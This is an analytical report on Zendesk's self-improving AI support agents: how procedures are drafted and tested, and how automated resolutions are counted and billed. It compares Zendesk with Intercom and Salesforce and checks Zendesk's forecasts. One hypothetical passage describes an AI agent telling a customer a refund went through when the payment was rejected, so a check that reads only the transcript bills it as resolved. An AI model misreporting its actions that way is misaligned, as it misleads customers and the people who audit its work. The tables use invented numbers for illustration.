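The drafts in the fifth step have been available since January 2026, when Zendesk (2026) advised administrators to check for new ones weekly. Zendesk (2026) announced that from 21 May, every company that bought Copilot would get three within 24 hours. But these procedures are for auto assist, the part of Copilot that suggests replies and actions to human agents, not for the AI agents that talk to customers. Forethought's Discover drafts Autoflows for Solve, which does talk to customers, so the purchase gave Zendesk drafted instructions for a customer-facing agent, which its own procedure drafts didn't provide.

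According to *Best practices for testing AI agents*, Zendesk provides a conversation simulator and also suggests testing in a sandbox, a separate copy of the software where mistakes do no harm. In *Test Suite*, Forethought's director of product, Wolfe, explains how the company's testing tool of that name works. A team writes or generates scenarios, such as a refund request with missing information or an API that fails, and states what should happen in each, for instance that the AI agent asks for an order number before doing anything else. The software plays out the whole conversation, marks each condition as pass or fail, and shows where the agent went wrong. Wolfe presents this as something a team does before releasing a change, and doesn't mention replaying real tickets.

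*Please test your AI agents like at all*, from the research firm Forrester, describes a spate of calls about organisations that had launched an AI agent without testing it. Organisations that do test their agents may struggle to interpret a failure. In *Auto Assist*, on Zendesk's forum, auto assist user Paul30 (2026) complained that when the AI departed from a procedure, testers had no way to ask which tag or phrase had caused it.

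Once a procedure is live, Zendesk shows how many tickets used it in the last 30 days, how often human agents accepted its suggestions, and how often they edited them. Since November 2025, administrators have also been able to compare a procedure's published versions and restore an old one, according to Zendesk (2025). These controls are useful, but the acceptance rate doesn't reliably measure whether suggestions are correct, because a hurried human agent may accept a wrong one.

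This process is slower than some of Zendesk's claims suggest. In May the company said that the loop improves automated responses "in real time". An AI agent can use a new help article within minutes of publication, but new procedure drafts come at most once a week, and each then waits for an administrator.

### From the warranty example to the March promise

In December 2025, three months before the Forethought deal, Zendesk published a hypothetical example of how the loop works. *Breaking through the automation glass ceiling with the Resolution Learning Loop* (Boyer, 2025) describes a manufacturer that suddenly gets many warranty claims for one piece of equipment. Kevin Boyer works in product marketing at Zendesk, so the example presumably shows the loop at its best.

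The AI agents don't recognise the problem and pass the claims to human agents. A monitoring report alerts the manufacturer. Zendesk's software helps an employee there confirm the cause and recommends an automatic reply for owners of that equipment. The employee then builds a workflow that checks the warranty terms, makes sure a replacement is in stock, authorises the shipment and notifies the account team. From the employee's plain-language description, the software also creates a small app that shows human agents the warranty details beside the ticket. Finally, the employee uses another tool to turn findings from the conversations into a help centre alert. The AI agents can then handle the claims, with a human approving each replacement if the company prefers.

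The software detects the spike, suggests a first response and makes everything quicker to build, but a person confirms the diagnosis, decides what to build and builds it. Boyer likewise describes the tools as ones that "help you" and "let you" do things.

In March, Zendesk said its self-improving agents would do the finding, drafting and testing without an administrator and "improve autonomously over time". In the same announcement, it said that the existing loop already improved continuously "without the need for manual retraining". That is true if retraining means changing a model's weights, which no administrator does anyway, but it is misleading if readers think it means that nobody has to do anything. CMSWire's *Zendesk acquires Forethought for self learning AI agents* interpreted it that way and said that no human needs to go in.

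When the deal closed two weeks later, Eggemeier said that "no one but Zendesk" was delivering self-improving agents like its own, according to Zendesk. Salesforce, a much larger rival, now offers much the same thing. Its *Boost resolution rates self learning AI agents* advertises a webinar about Casey, an AI agent that goes through old cases, finds gaps, and builds, tests and deploys workflows to fill them. Salesforce presents human approval before release as a selling point.

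Boyer also warned that one obstacle to the loop was conversation data "sitting in bolted-on external AI agents", which a company would first have to combine with the rest of its data. Forethought was such an add-on for the Zendesk customers who used it, so bringing it into the platform should help them. But Zendesk also sells Forethought's agents to companies that keep their tickets in other software, and by Boyer's reasoning the loop should work less well for those companies.

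The strongest case for the loop is that people do a shrinking share of the work. Zendesk's Admin copilot makes more than 70 kinds of recommendation for changing a company's settings. Kaizen Gaming, a betting company, saves an average of 11 hours of administrator work a week with it, according to Gulrajani's note for the advisory firm Info-Tech, *Zendesk Bets on AI That Solves, Not Just Deflects*. The figure comes from Zendesk's side, and it measures time saved rather than whether customers got better answers.

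### How much of a company's knowledge is ready

At Zendesk's Relate conference in May 2026, Eggemeier gave figures for how far AI agents could get with companies' existing written material. As Forrester reported them, 27% of "knowledge artifacts" were ready immediately, and another 28% were "unlockable resolutions" blocked by a specific knowledge gap.

These figures can't be added to conclude that AI could soon resolve 55% of requests, because one counts knowledge artifacts and the other counts resolved requests. A knowledge artifact is presumably something like a help article. One good article on delivery times might resolve a thousand requests, while fifty others might resolve none.

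The figures may come from a tool that Zendesk had launched a few weeks earlier. On 30 April, Zendesk (2026) announced an automation potential report, which sorts the topics of a company's tickets into "Ready to automate" and "Knowledge gaps". These groups resemble Eggemeier's. If his numbers came from such reports, they would be shares of topics or tickets and could be added together. This is a guess, as Zendesk hasn't confirmed the connection.

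Zendesk explains that the tool's report estimates how many tickets AI could resolve from the number that a human agent solved with a single reply. If the shop had 100 late-parcel tickets last month and an agent solved 40 of them that way, the estimated rate is 40%. At the report's assumed $3.50 and ten minutes per ticket, the estimated savings are $140 and nearly seven hours. But the agent may have issued a refund before replying, which a new help article can't do, and the shop's actual cost per ticket may be quite different.

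Forrester's main point was that even a documented policy may not be ready for an AI agent. An AI agent won't ask a colleague what an unclear rule means, so somebody has to write down the conditions, the exceptions and, for example, what to do when a carrier has no record of a parcel. Forrester considers this work, more than the technology, the main limit on AI in customer service. The games company Supercell has reorganised around this work. Christina Diaz of Supercell said its human agents were becoming "service engineers" who design the work that AI agents do.

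In an interview for *Inside Zendesk's Service Dividend in Action* (Swinscoe, 2026), Eggemeier said that Zendesk's own copilots had found gaps in its product documentation. The company's support team then rewrote the documentation, using time that automation had freed up.

Forrester concluded that Zendesk "has yet to prove the true autonomy" of the loop. Zendesk doesn't appear to have answered directly. Pearce's article in June and Upadhyay's in July repeated that the system learns from every interaction. Upadhyay also reported that at the ticket seller SeatGeek, automated resolutions rose by 6 percent in four months and customers' satisfaction with the AI more than doubled. It isn't clear whether the 6 percent is relative or in percentage points. Boyer had already cited SeatGeek's satisfaction scores in December, so at least that part of the improvement came before Zendesk acquired Forethought.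 Neither account separates the effect of the loop from the effect of work by SeatGeek's staff.

Forrester's judgement is fair until Zendesk publishes data that could settle the question. The data would need to show how many generated procedures went live without an edit, and how the requests they covered turned out afterwards compared with similar requests where nothing had changed.

### What researchers have found

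Research on AI agents that learn from experience is more encouraging about whether the idea can work, and more specific about when it fails.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb, is the closest to a real service department. It studies software that drafts replies for human support agents. As they worked, the human agents chose between pairs of drafts, recorded whether they had used one and why, marked whether its source articles were relevant, and noted missing knowledge. Airbnb used these judgements to update its models, so in this case the weights did change. In a pilot in the United States, the software's searches found 11.7% more of the relevant material, its replies became 8.4% more helpful, and human agents adopted them 4.5% more often. Retraining took weeks instead of months. However, the improvement depended on people labelling examples as they worked, and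 the pilot measured the quality of drafts, not how well an AI agent would handle tasks such as issuing refunds on its own.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, improved an AI agent without changing the model's weights. The agent kept a playbook of short notes. After each task, one model reviewed what had happened and another added or revised individual notes. The researchers tested this on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as shopping, payments and email. On the standard tests, the agent's success rate rose from 63.7% to 76.2% when it had correct solutions to learn from, and to 75.0% when it could see only the results of running its own code.

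The same method could also make an agent worse. In a test of labelling figures in financial reports, the score of an agent that learned as it worked, without being given the correct answers, fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. In the apps, the agent could see whether an action had gone through. With the financial labels it had no such signal, and it took notes based on its own mistakes. A late-parcel refund is somewhere in between, because the payment system can confirm that the money moved but not that the customer was entitled to it.

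The researchers also found that letting a model rewrite its notes from scratch is risky. With an earlier method, the model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than with no notes at all. This is a reason for a shop to prefer small edits that an administrator can see, and to keep the old versions.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues describe a problem with stored cases in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). When a new task resembled a stored one, their AI agents tended to produce a similar answer, even when the stored answer was wrong. The agents then stored the error as another example to follow. Storing only cases that passed a check, and deleting those that proved unhelpful, improved performance by an average of ten percentage points over storing everything. The tasks included searching patient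 records and planning a car's movements, so the size of the gain may differ in customer service, though agents there very likely copy stored answers too.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Suppose a new employee at our shop misreads the policy and refunds the delivery charge on parcels that are exactly two days late. The customers are pleased, and the tickets close after one reply. Software looking for successful examples would rate these tickets highly, and the draft procedure may adopt the employee's rule. Testing the draft against human agents' past decisions would make things worse, because the draft would match the mistake. The test needs answers that somebody has worked out from the written policy. It also needs cases at the boundary, such as a parcel two days late, which gets no refund, and one three days late, which does.

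The answer in an old ticket can also be correct when the ticket closes but outdated a week later. If the shop changes its threshold from two days to three on the first of the month, a draft produced on the eighth will rely on 30 days of tickets, about three quarters of which follow the old rule. The freshness score won't help if the old policy article is less than six months old. A few test cases dated after the change would expose the problem if one involves a parcel exactly three days late, the only case where the two rules give different results. The administrator should also search the help centre for the old number, since an AI agent that finds both versions may use either.

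A subtler mistake is to count customers who gave up as satisfied. The software will then favour procedures that just send people a link to the delivery policy. Gulrajani notes that many customers whose requests a bot has supposedly dealt with write again by email or chat a few days later, more annoyed than before. Zendesk has a second AI check whether a request was solved before billing for it, but a transcript alone may not show why a customer stopped writing. Simulated conversations won't reveal this either unless the simulated customer is allowed to give up. The shop has to check whether the same person wrote again within a week, on any channel, and whether the payment system shows a refund for everyone who was owed one.

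Finally, an agent may apply a good procedure to requests that another procedure should handle. If it uses the new procedure whenever a customer complains that a parcel is late, it will also use it for parcels that never arrived. A customer whose $80 lamp is missing would get back only the $6 delivery fee, and the conversation would end. Every test of late-parcel refunds would still pass, so to catch the error the shop has to rerun the tests for similar requests, including those that worked before and that nobody meant to change. Programmers routinely do this and call it regression testing. Wolfe gives it as one of the main reasons to use Forethought's Test Suite.

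### A before-and-after test

The shop can check for several of these mistakes at once with held-out tickets, which are real tickets the software did not use to write the draft. If the draft came from September's tickets, the shop can use October's.

An administrator picks 100 tickets about deliveries and writes down the correct outcome for each under the current policy. The AI agent then handles all of them twice, once with the old instructions and once with the new procedure. Both runs have to use the same language model, or the shop won't know which change made the difference. The actions should run on a copy of the order and payment systems, so that no money moves. If the AI agent asks a question that the original customer never answered, somebody has to supply the reply.

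The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the customer's case called for | Tickets | Right before | Right after | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refund of the delivery charge | 40 | 10 | 36 | 27 | 1 |
| A polite refusal | 20 | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| A human agent, because the parcel never arrived | 20 | 17 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Tracking information | 20 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
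| Total | 100 | 64 | 82 | 27 | 9 |

The success rate rose from 64% to 82%, and luck is an unlikely explanation. The result changed on 36 tickets and improved on 27 of them. If the procedure made no difference and each change were equally likely to be good or bad, 27 or more would be improvements about once in 500 tries.

The shop still shouldn't release this version. It now pays three customers who aren't owed anything and mishandles five more people whose parcels are missing. These are the costly errors, and the total alone doesn't show them.

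The total also exaggerates the benefit, because the administrator deliberately chose a lot of refund requests. Suppose that in a normal month only 10% of delivery tickets call for a refund and 5% for a refusal, while 15% concern missing parcels and 70% are simple tracking questions. With the success rates from the table, the old instructions would get this many right:

$$0.10 \times \tfrac{10}{40} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{18}{20} + 0.15 \times \tfrac{17}{20} + 0.70 \times \tfrac{19}{20} \approx 86\%$$

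The same sum for the new procedure gives about 88%. An 18-point improvement in the test becomes a two-point improvement in the shop.

Both faults look fixable. The procedure should apply only when the carrier has recorded a delivery, and an engineer can have the refund action count the days itself. The shop then needs to test the repaired agent on new tickets, say from November. It chose the repairs by studying October's tickets, so a good score on those would be weak evidence that the agent had improved.

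## Counting and paying for resolutions

Live conversations don't come with the right answers already written down, as the old tickets that an administrator uses to test an AI agent do. Zendesk's software classifies which conversations the AI agent resolved, and this determines both the success rate on the shop's dashboard and the charge on its bill.

### How a conversation comes to count

When the customer writes on Friday evening about the late parcel, the AI agent finds the order, refunds the delivery charge and says so. If the customer objects and the AI agent escalates, the conversation can't count as resolved by AI. If the customer writes nothing more, Zendesk waits 72 hours. According to Zendesk's help page, a second language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request.

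*Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* (Marshall, 2025) describes another step, in which fixed rules check that the customer had a genuine support request and that the AI agent handled it from start to finish. Marshall, who works on AI products at Zendesk, calls the 72-hour window "generous".

Zendesk's earlier terms were less generous. As late as March 2026, a Zendesk help article gave the default for chats with its advanced AI agents as two hours after the customer's first message, which a company could extend to 72. For simpler chat agents, the AI check had to confirm only that the response was relevant, a much lower standard than confirming that it solved the problem. The conversation also had to end in a suitable way, such as at the last step of a scripted answer.

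On 18 May 2026, Zendesk began sorting every conversation into one of four categories, which Zendesk (2026) defines roughly as follows:

- **Unassisted conversation:** the customer got only small talk or system messages, and the software automated nothing. Somebody says hello and leaves.
- **Assisted escalation:** the AI agent contributed something, such as asking for the order number, before a human agent finished the job.
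- **Contained resolution:** the AI agent handled a real request alone and the customer didn't come back.
- **Verified resolution:** the same, with further signs that the outcome was complete and satisfactory.

According to the help page, a conversation that fails the AI check after 72 hours falls into the third category, contained resolutions. Some of these customers will have got what they needed, but "resolution" is a generous term because Zendesk's own software did not confirm that their problems were solved.

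Zendesk now bills only verified resolutions. When it made this change, it also stopped charging for one type of automatic email reply, which previously could count as a resolution just because nobody had answered it within 72 hours.

### A rate that rose overnight

The automated resolution rate is the number that managers usually quote. Write *U* for unassisted conversations, *A* for assisted escalations, *C* for contained resolutions and *V* for verified ones. Zendesk's two formulas are then:

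$$\text{before 18 May 2026:}\quad \frac{V}{U+A+C+V}\times 100$$

$$\text{since 18 May 2026:}\quad \frac{C+V}{U+A+C+V}\times 100$$

Suppose our shop's AI agent has 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 150 are unassisted, 250 are assisted escalations, 200 are contained and 400 are verified. The old formula gives 400 / 1,000, or 40%, and the new one gives 600 / 1,000, or 60%. Customers get the same service and the shop pays the same bill under either formula.

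Zendesk warned customers that they might see an increase and gave two reasons for the change. The old categories dated from before AI agents could carry out tasks, so they no longer reflected the agents' "true value". Customers had also found it unclear which categories led to a charge. Both are good reasons to report contained and verified resolutions separately, but neither explains why Zendesk had to add them together under the old name. Companies can still calculate the stricter rate by dividing verified resolutions by the total.

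Zendesk also reclassified up to two years of past conversations, so the dashboard uses the same definitions throughout. But a figure someone copied into a presentation in April won't change. If the shop's manager compares that 40% with the 60% on the dashboard in June, the AI agent will seem to have improved by 20 percentage points.

The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. Leaving out the 150 unassisted conversations, on the grounds that they contained no request, gives a rate of 71% for the same month.

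### How often the check could be wrong

The AI agent finished 600 of the 1,000 conversations alone. Suppose it truly solved 400 of them, and that the check passes 90% of the solved ones and 20% of the rest. (Both percentages are invented.)

| | Truly solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check: verified, billed | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Fails the check: contained, free | 40 | 160 | 200 |
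| Total | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The shop pays for 40 conversations that solved nothing and gets 40 real solutions free. These errors cancel out, so the total bill is right even though one charge in ten is wrong. But the new 60% rate includes 200 customers who still have their problem.

The errors stop cancelling if the AI agent gets worse. Suppose it truly solves only 200 of the 600. The same check now passes 180 of those and 80 of the other 400, so 80 of 260 charges are wrong, or 31%. In general, if the agent solves a share *s* of the conversations it finishes, and the check passes a share *h* of the solved ones and *f* of the unsolved ones, then

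$$\text{share of charges that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-s)}{hs + f(1-s)}$$

Wrong charges will therefore be most common for the requests that the AI agent handles worst. An overall accuracy figure for the check would not show this pattern, and Zendesk's help pages and May announcements give no error rates.

A check that reads only the transcript also can't see whether an action went through. (The τ-bench tests avoid this by looking at the database.)

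Suppose the AI agent writes "I've refunded your $6", but the payment system has rejected the request. The transcript shows no sign of the failure, and the customer waits because they know refunds can take a week to reach a card. By the time they write again, the 72 hours have passed and the shop has paid for a resolution. If the AI agent then deals with the second conversation, the shop may pay again, because Zendesk's promise not to charge twice for the same issue covers only customers who return within the window.

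Marshall's first example of a false resolution is similar to this. A customer asks about a refund, the software replies that refunds take five to seven business days, and the conversation ends without anyone confirming that the refund exists. Marshall accuses other companies of counting such conversations as resolved. Zendesk's check should catch this example because the missing answer is visible in the text, but it has no obvious way to catch a confident false statement.

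The only accuracy figures from real conversations come from annoyed customers. Shawna11 (2024) invited feedback on Zendesk's forum in *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* before charging began, and several customers had already checked their own data. One wrote that in about 60% of the "automated resolutions", the person had left the conversation. Another put false resolutions at half or more, and a third thought only 10% were real. A fourth faced a charge for 2,100 resolutions in 30 days, although only 401 of those customers had said the answer solved their problem.

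Zendesk staff acknowledged some of this, replying that the trial had wrongly counted conversations in which the bot hadn't understood the customer and some that involved human agents. They announced fixes and said they were still correcting false positives.

These numbers are poor evidence about the check in 2026. People who complain on a forum aren't a fair sample, the language models of early 2024 were much weaker, and Zendesk has changed its rules since. Counting only customers who say they are satisfied would also be too strict, because many people whose refund went through never write back. But the thread shows that Zendesk's count and a customer's own count can differ by a factor of two or more, and that Zendesk found real errors after customers checked.

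### What a customer can audit

In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) announced a table of the individual resolutions behind a company's usage. It lists the ticket number, type of automation and time of each resolution from 4 March 2026 onward. Zendesk keeps each entry for up to two years. Some entries will have no ticket number if the company has switched off tickets for AI agent conversations, so it is better to switch tickets on before the numbers are needed.

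Accounts on Zendesk's newer pricing get more detail, through a dashboard that shows which category each conversation fell into and whether a Zendesk or a Forethought agent handled it, with links to the ticket or the conversation. For Zendesk's own AI agents, the conversation page also gives the reason for the category, according to Zendesk's guide to the new pricing. An administrator who disagrees with a category can contact Zendesk's customer support. The help page sets no criteria or deadline for such disputes.

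A useful audit checks more than the transcript. The shop could pick 100 verified resolutions at random, look up each one in the order and payment systems, and search for later messages from the same customer. If ten turn out to be unsolved, the true unsolved share is probably between 5% and 18%, or 20 to 72 wrong charges a month for a shop with 400 verified resolutions.

At $1.50 each, those charges total $30 to $108, which may be less than the wages of the person doing the checking. Finding customers who left without help is a better reason for a small shop to audit than recovering money. For that purpose, the contained resolutions, which cost nothing, deserve at least as much attention as the ones the shop pays for.

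### Seats, resolutions and allowances

Zendesk introduced its current charge per resolution on 14 August 2024. Resolutions cost $1.50 each if a company commits to at least 100 in advance and $2 each if it pays as it goes. Tutova still gave both prices at the end of November 2026. Computer Weekly reported discounts for larger volumes.

These charges come on top of seat fees, which range from about $19 to $169 per seat a month with annual billing, according to My AskAI's *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained*. My AskAI, which sells its own AI agents, points out that resolution fees grow as the AI agent gets better. The pricing is designed that way, since a better AI agent should leave less work for people.

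Each seat comes with some AI resolutions. Under the 2024 model, Zendesk included a number of resolutions per seat. Under a newer model, Zendesk includes an amount in dollars. The third column below converts the old allowance at $1.50 a resolution:

| Zendesk Suite plan | 2024 model, per seat a month | Worth | Newer model, per seat a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 5 resolutions | $7.50 | $2 |
| Growth and Professional | 10 resolutions | $15 | $5 |
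| Enterprise | 15 resolutions | $22.50 | $10 |
| Most an account can get in a year | 10,000 resolutions | $15,000 | $5,000 |

If a resolution still costs $1.50, the newer allowance is worth less than half the old one on every plan. Zendesk doesn't publish the newer model's price and tells customers to ask its sales department. The newer allowance also expires every month, while the old one normally lasted a year, so a shop that gets most of its late parcels in December can't save up its allowance for that month.

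Both models are in use. Zendesk's *Documentation resources for understanding automated resolution usage* says Zendesk will give customers 30 days' notice before moving them to the newer one, typically at renewal. After the move, customers no longer have to buy a separate add-on for the advanced AI agent features.

According to the help pages for the newer model, each category costs a different amount depending on its value, but assisted escalations and contained resolutions don't draw on the allowance at all. Perhaps Zendesk wrote the general description before it settled the details. The allowance is already set up to pay for any of the three categories, so Zendesk could start charging for assisted escalations and contained resolutions without building a new system. A buyer may want the contract to rule that out.

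Companies that buy Forethought's agents through Zendesk get no allowance and can't opt out of extra charges. Other customers can have Zendesk pause the AI agents when their allowance runs out. In the 2024 forum thread, one customer worried that a competitor could use a script to start thousands of trivial conversations and run up a company's bill. Zendesk now excludes spam and routine exchanges, which should stop a crude attack. A script that asked sensible questions and then stopped replying would be harder to exclude, and a Forethought customer couldn't cap the resulting charges.

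### Zendesk Unlimited

In November 2026, Zendesk introduced Zendesk Unlimited, a set of plans with no seat fees and no limit on how many employees can use the software. A subscribing company sets an "outcome budget" and pays from $0.99 for a conversational outcome and from $0.15 for an operational one, which Tutova describes as a back-office task that AI completes. The plans are in early access, and the older plans remain on sale. Eggemeier told Tutova that Zendesk eventually wants to stop charging for seats altogether.

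The $0.99 price is about a third lower than $1.50, but the two prices cover different things. Zendesk defines a conversational outcome as an issue resolved in a Zendesk conversation "whether by AI, a human, or both". Under the older plans, a human agent with a seat can solve any number of tickets at no further charge. Under Unlimited, the shop pays Zendesk $0.99 for each ticket a human agent solves, on top of the agent's wages.

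*Zendesk launches outcome AI platform with new pricing* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who praised Zendesk for tying spending on AI to verified resolutions, but that description fits the $1.50 charge better than it fits Unlimited.

### The same thousand conversations under each plan

The earlier example month, with 400 verified resolutions and 250 escalations, would produce 650 outcomes under Unlimited if human agents solved every escalation. Most shops also get tickets that never reach the AI agent. If human agents solved 250 of those, the total would be 900.

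For the older plans, assume Suite Professional at $115 per seat a month, a price from the comparison site CompareStacks' *Pricing behavior*, with ten free resolutions per seat. The monthly cost is then:

| Plan | Two seats | Ten seats |
|---|---|---|
| Seats plus committed resolutions at $1.50 | $230 + $570 = $800 | $1,150 + $450 = $1,600 |
| Seats plus pay-as-you-go resolutions at $2 | $230 + $760 = $990 | $1,150 + $600 = $1,750 |
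| Unlimited, 650 outcomes | $643.50 | $643.50 |
| Unlimited, 900 outcomes | $891 | $891 |

If the month also included 300 operational outcomes, Unlimited would cost another $45. It isn't clear whether a refund that the AI agent issues during a conversation counts as an operational outcome.

With *n* seats and committed resolutions, the older plan costs 115*n* + 1.5 × (400 − 10*n*), or $600 + $100*n*. At 900 outcomes, it is cheaper than Unlimited for one or two seats and more expensive for three or more. Unlimited suits the shop with ten seats very well. The human agents' workload stays the same in this comparison, so that shop is one where many people log in occasionally, such as warehouse staff who look for missing parcels.

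Paying per outcome suits a busy service department much less. A $115 seat costs about as much as 116 conversational outcomes, and a full-time human agent who solves 25 tickets a day reaches that number within a week. At 500 tickets a month, the department would owe Zendesk $495 for that one agent's work. Seats are the better choice for such a department unless Zendesk offers it a much lower price per outcome or AI takes over most of the tickets.

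These calculations leave out Copilot, which costs $600 a year per person, or $50 a month, on Zendesk's AWS Marketplace listing. Adding it raises the two-seat shop's cheapest older plan from $800 to $900 a month, almost exactly the price of 900 outcomes. The AI tools included in Unlimited depend on the tier, and $0.99 per outcome is only the starting price.

### How Fin and Salesforce charge

Intercom, a competitor of Zendesk, charges $0.99 per resolution for its AI agent, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer asks for no further help after the AI's last answer. Intercom charges for these "assumed" resolutions as well as ones the customer has confirmed, but not for conversations in which Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies.

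Fin's definition is therefore closer to Zendesk's contained and verified resolutions together. If Fin had finished the same 600 conversations, with none abandoned after a question, Intercom would charge $0.99 for each, or $594. Zendesk would charge $1.50 for each of the 400 verified resolutions, or $600. Intercom's price per resolution is about a third lower, but each company would collect about $1.50 for every problem it actually solved.

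Intercom now also charges for some escalations. If a company designs a procedure that ends with a human agent, Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes its part. For instance, Fin might collect photos of a broken lamp before a person decides on the refund. *Understanding Fin outcomes*, published by Intercom, argues that the company is still paying for value because it chose that ending. Intercom also lists a $9.99 charge when Fin identifies a promising sales lead. It never charges more than once per conversation.

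Salesforce charges for Agentforce, its AI agent product, per conversation, per AI action through prepaid credits, or per user, according to a guide to AI pricing by Pulse. The price per conversation was $2 at launch, and buyers would need to confirm the current one. At $2, our shop's 1,000 conversations would cost up to $2,000, regardless of how many the AI agent solved.

The advantage of paying per action instead of per resolution is that the two sides can count actions without arguing about whether the customer was happy. The disadvantage is that the shop also pays for unsuccessful attempts. If the AI agent looks up the wrong order, then looks up the right one and escalates anyway, the shop pays for two lookups and still needs a person to handle the request.

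### Who gains when the count is wrong

Zendesk runs the check that determines which conversations it charges for. Suppose it made the check slightly more lenient, so that 30% of unsolved conversations passed instead of 20%. In our example, the number of charges would rise from 400 to 420, increasing Zendesk's income from them by 5%, and the share of wrong charges would rise from 10% to 14%. An audit of 100 conversations couldn't reliably detect the difference, since finding 10% wrong charges in the sample is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. The check could become more lenient without anyone at Zendesk intending it. It would become stricter, and Zendesk would lose money, if the team adjusted it after complaints about wrong charges but heard no complaints about resolutions that went uncharged. The shop can't see which adjustments Zendesk makes.

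In May, Zendesk said that it charges only for results that the AI agent achieved from start to finish and that a dedicated evaluation model "independently confirmed". Using a separate model is better than letting the AI agent grade its own work. But Zendesk chooses that model, writes its instructions and decides what counts as a pass, so the confirmation is not independent of Zendesk.

Zendesk does have reasons to check resolutions honestly. Customers can read the conversations behind the charges, and they can leave when their contract ends. Zendesk also bears the cost of conversations it can't bill. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* calls this the first time a company like Zendesk has taken that risk, although Zendesk had already been charging per resolution for almost two years. Forrester also thinks the model brings what customers pay closer to the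 results they get.

A seller that charges per resolution can lose money on each one. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, report that Intercom priced Fin at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. Fin later became profitable. A seller in that position can improve its margin by solving more problems per conversation, which helps everyone, or by using a cheaper model, which may not help customers. The paper also cites a 2026 survey of companies building AI products, in which 23% charged for outcomes, up from 18% six months earlier.

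Charging per AI resolution gives the seller a reason to discourage escalations, because it earns nothing when a conversation reaches a human agent. The shop decides when its AI agent should escalate, so it should be wary if Zendesk advises letting the AI try a few more answers first. Unlimited removes this problem, since Zendesk gets its $0.99 whether AI or a human agent solves the ticket. But it also weakens Zendesk's reason to automate, because Zendesk earns the same either way and the shop pays for the human labour.

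Under the old formula for the resolution rate, a more lenient check would have raised both the rate and the bill, and customers tend to notice their bills. Contained resolutions now raise the rate without adding to the bill, so neither side has a financial reason to question them. The shop's service manager may even welcome a higher rate to show the board.

Charging per resolution can also give buyers a reason to limit their use of the AI agent. A shop that pays $1.50 for every resolution pays as much for telling a customer when a parcel will arrive as for handling a complicated refund, so it may do better to answer simple questions another way, such as with a tracking link on its website. Where wages are low, a shop may not want the AI agent at all. One customer in South Asia wrote in the forum thread that a human agent could resolve a ticket for a quarter of the price of Zendesk's bot.

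A large buyer can negotiate some of this into its contract. It could ask Zendesk to refund the charge if the same customer returns with the same problem within 14 days, on any channel, or if the payment system shows that a refund promised to the customer never went out. It could also ask Zendesk to give notice before changing the check, and to run the old and new versions on the same month of conversations so both sides can see how the change affects the bill.

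## Testing the forecast that AI would handle more requests than people

When it announced the purchase in March 2026, Zendesk wrote that it "expects autonomous AI to handle more service interactions than humans this year". It didn't define "handle" or specify whether phone calls counted. It also didn't say whether the forecast covered only its own customers or every company with a service department.

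The definition of "handle" alone can change whether AI handled more requests than people. In the month used for the billing example, our shop's AI agent had 1,000 conversations: 150 unassisted and 250 assisted escalations, and 200 contained and 400 verified resolutions. Suppose another 250 tickets went straight to human agents, who finished everything they received.

| "Handle" means | AI agent | Human agents | Is the forecast true at this shop? |
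|---|---|---|---|
| Give the customer some real help | 850 | 500 | Yes |
| Finish the request alone | 600 | 500 | Yes |
| Solve the problem, as far as a check can tell | 400 | Up to 500 | Probably not |

The last row is slightly biased against the AI agent because nobody runs the same check on the human agents' tickets, and some of those 500 customers will have given up too.

"This year" is also ambiguous. If AI's share of requests rose steadily from 35% in January to 55% in December, AI would be ahead by the end of the year, but people would have handled more requests over the whole year.

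Zendesk could use its records to settle most of this question for its own customers. It bills for verified resolutions and counts contained ones, so it would only have to publish the totals for all accounts beside the number of tickets that human agents solved. Its announcements give no such totals. Nobody has equivalent records for all companies, so testing the forecast more broadly would require counts from a representative sample of service departments, including their phone lines. Finding out whether AI or people solved more problems would also require auditing a sample of the requests.

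### The shares that Zendesk reports

In March, Zendesk also said that its AI agents routinely resolve over 80% of interactions "end-to-end" for "a broad customer base". Zendesk's sentence ends "with human and autonomous agents working in concert", which is puzzling, because a request that an AI agent resolves from end to end doesn't need a human agent. Zendesk may have meant that people deal with the rest, or that people helped with some of the 80%. "A broad customer base" is vague too, and could describe any group of customers from several industries.

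Three months earlier, Boyer had treated 80% as a goal. He wrote that more than 20,000 customers used Zendesk's AI platform and gave automation rates for two of them. SeatGeek had automated over half of its support interactions, and Lyon's airport had reached 85%. He used the airport to show that 80% was achievable, which suggests that most customers had not reached it. An airport is also a favourable case, since many passengers presumably ask the same few questions about flights, parking and luggage.

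The newest figure is from the end of November, when Eggemeier told Tutova that AI agents resolve between 80 and 90% of interactions at Zendesk's most advanced customers. The interview's headline is a different claim, that AI does up to 90% of Zendesk's customer service. November's figure is also hard to compare with March's because the resolution rate has included contained resolutions since May.

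Two studies of Zendesk's customers suggest much lower shares. Zendesk commissioned Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Zendesk* (2025), which drew on interviews with eight managers at seven organisations. Forrester combined their experiences into one imaginary company with $1.5 billion in annual revenue. AI agents resolved 30% of that company's inquiries, mainly simple ones about things like order tracking, opening hours and returns. Because Zendesk had an incentive to want a high figure, this is decent evidence that a typical large customer was well below 80% in July 2025. It is less useful as a guide to December 2026, because AI agents have improved a lot since.

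In the more recent study, *The Quantifiable Impact of Zendesk AI Solutions*, Marsh (2026) surveyed more than 30 customers for Nucleus Research, which calls the survey independent and names no sponsor. Their automated resolution rates had risen by an average of 110%, but Marsh doesn't give the rates themselves. A 110% rise could take a customer from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 84%. A customer with that rise would now be above half only if it had started at about 24% or higher.

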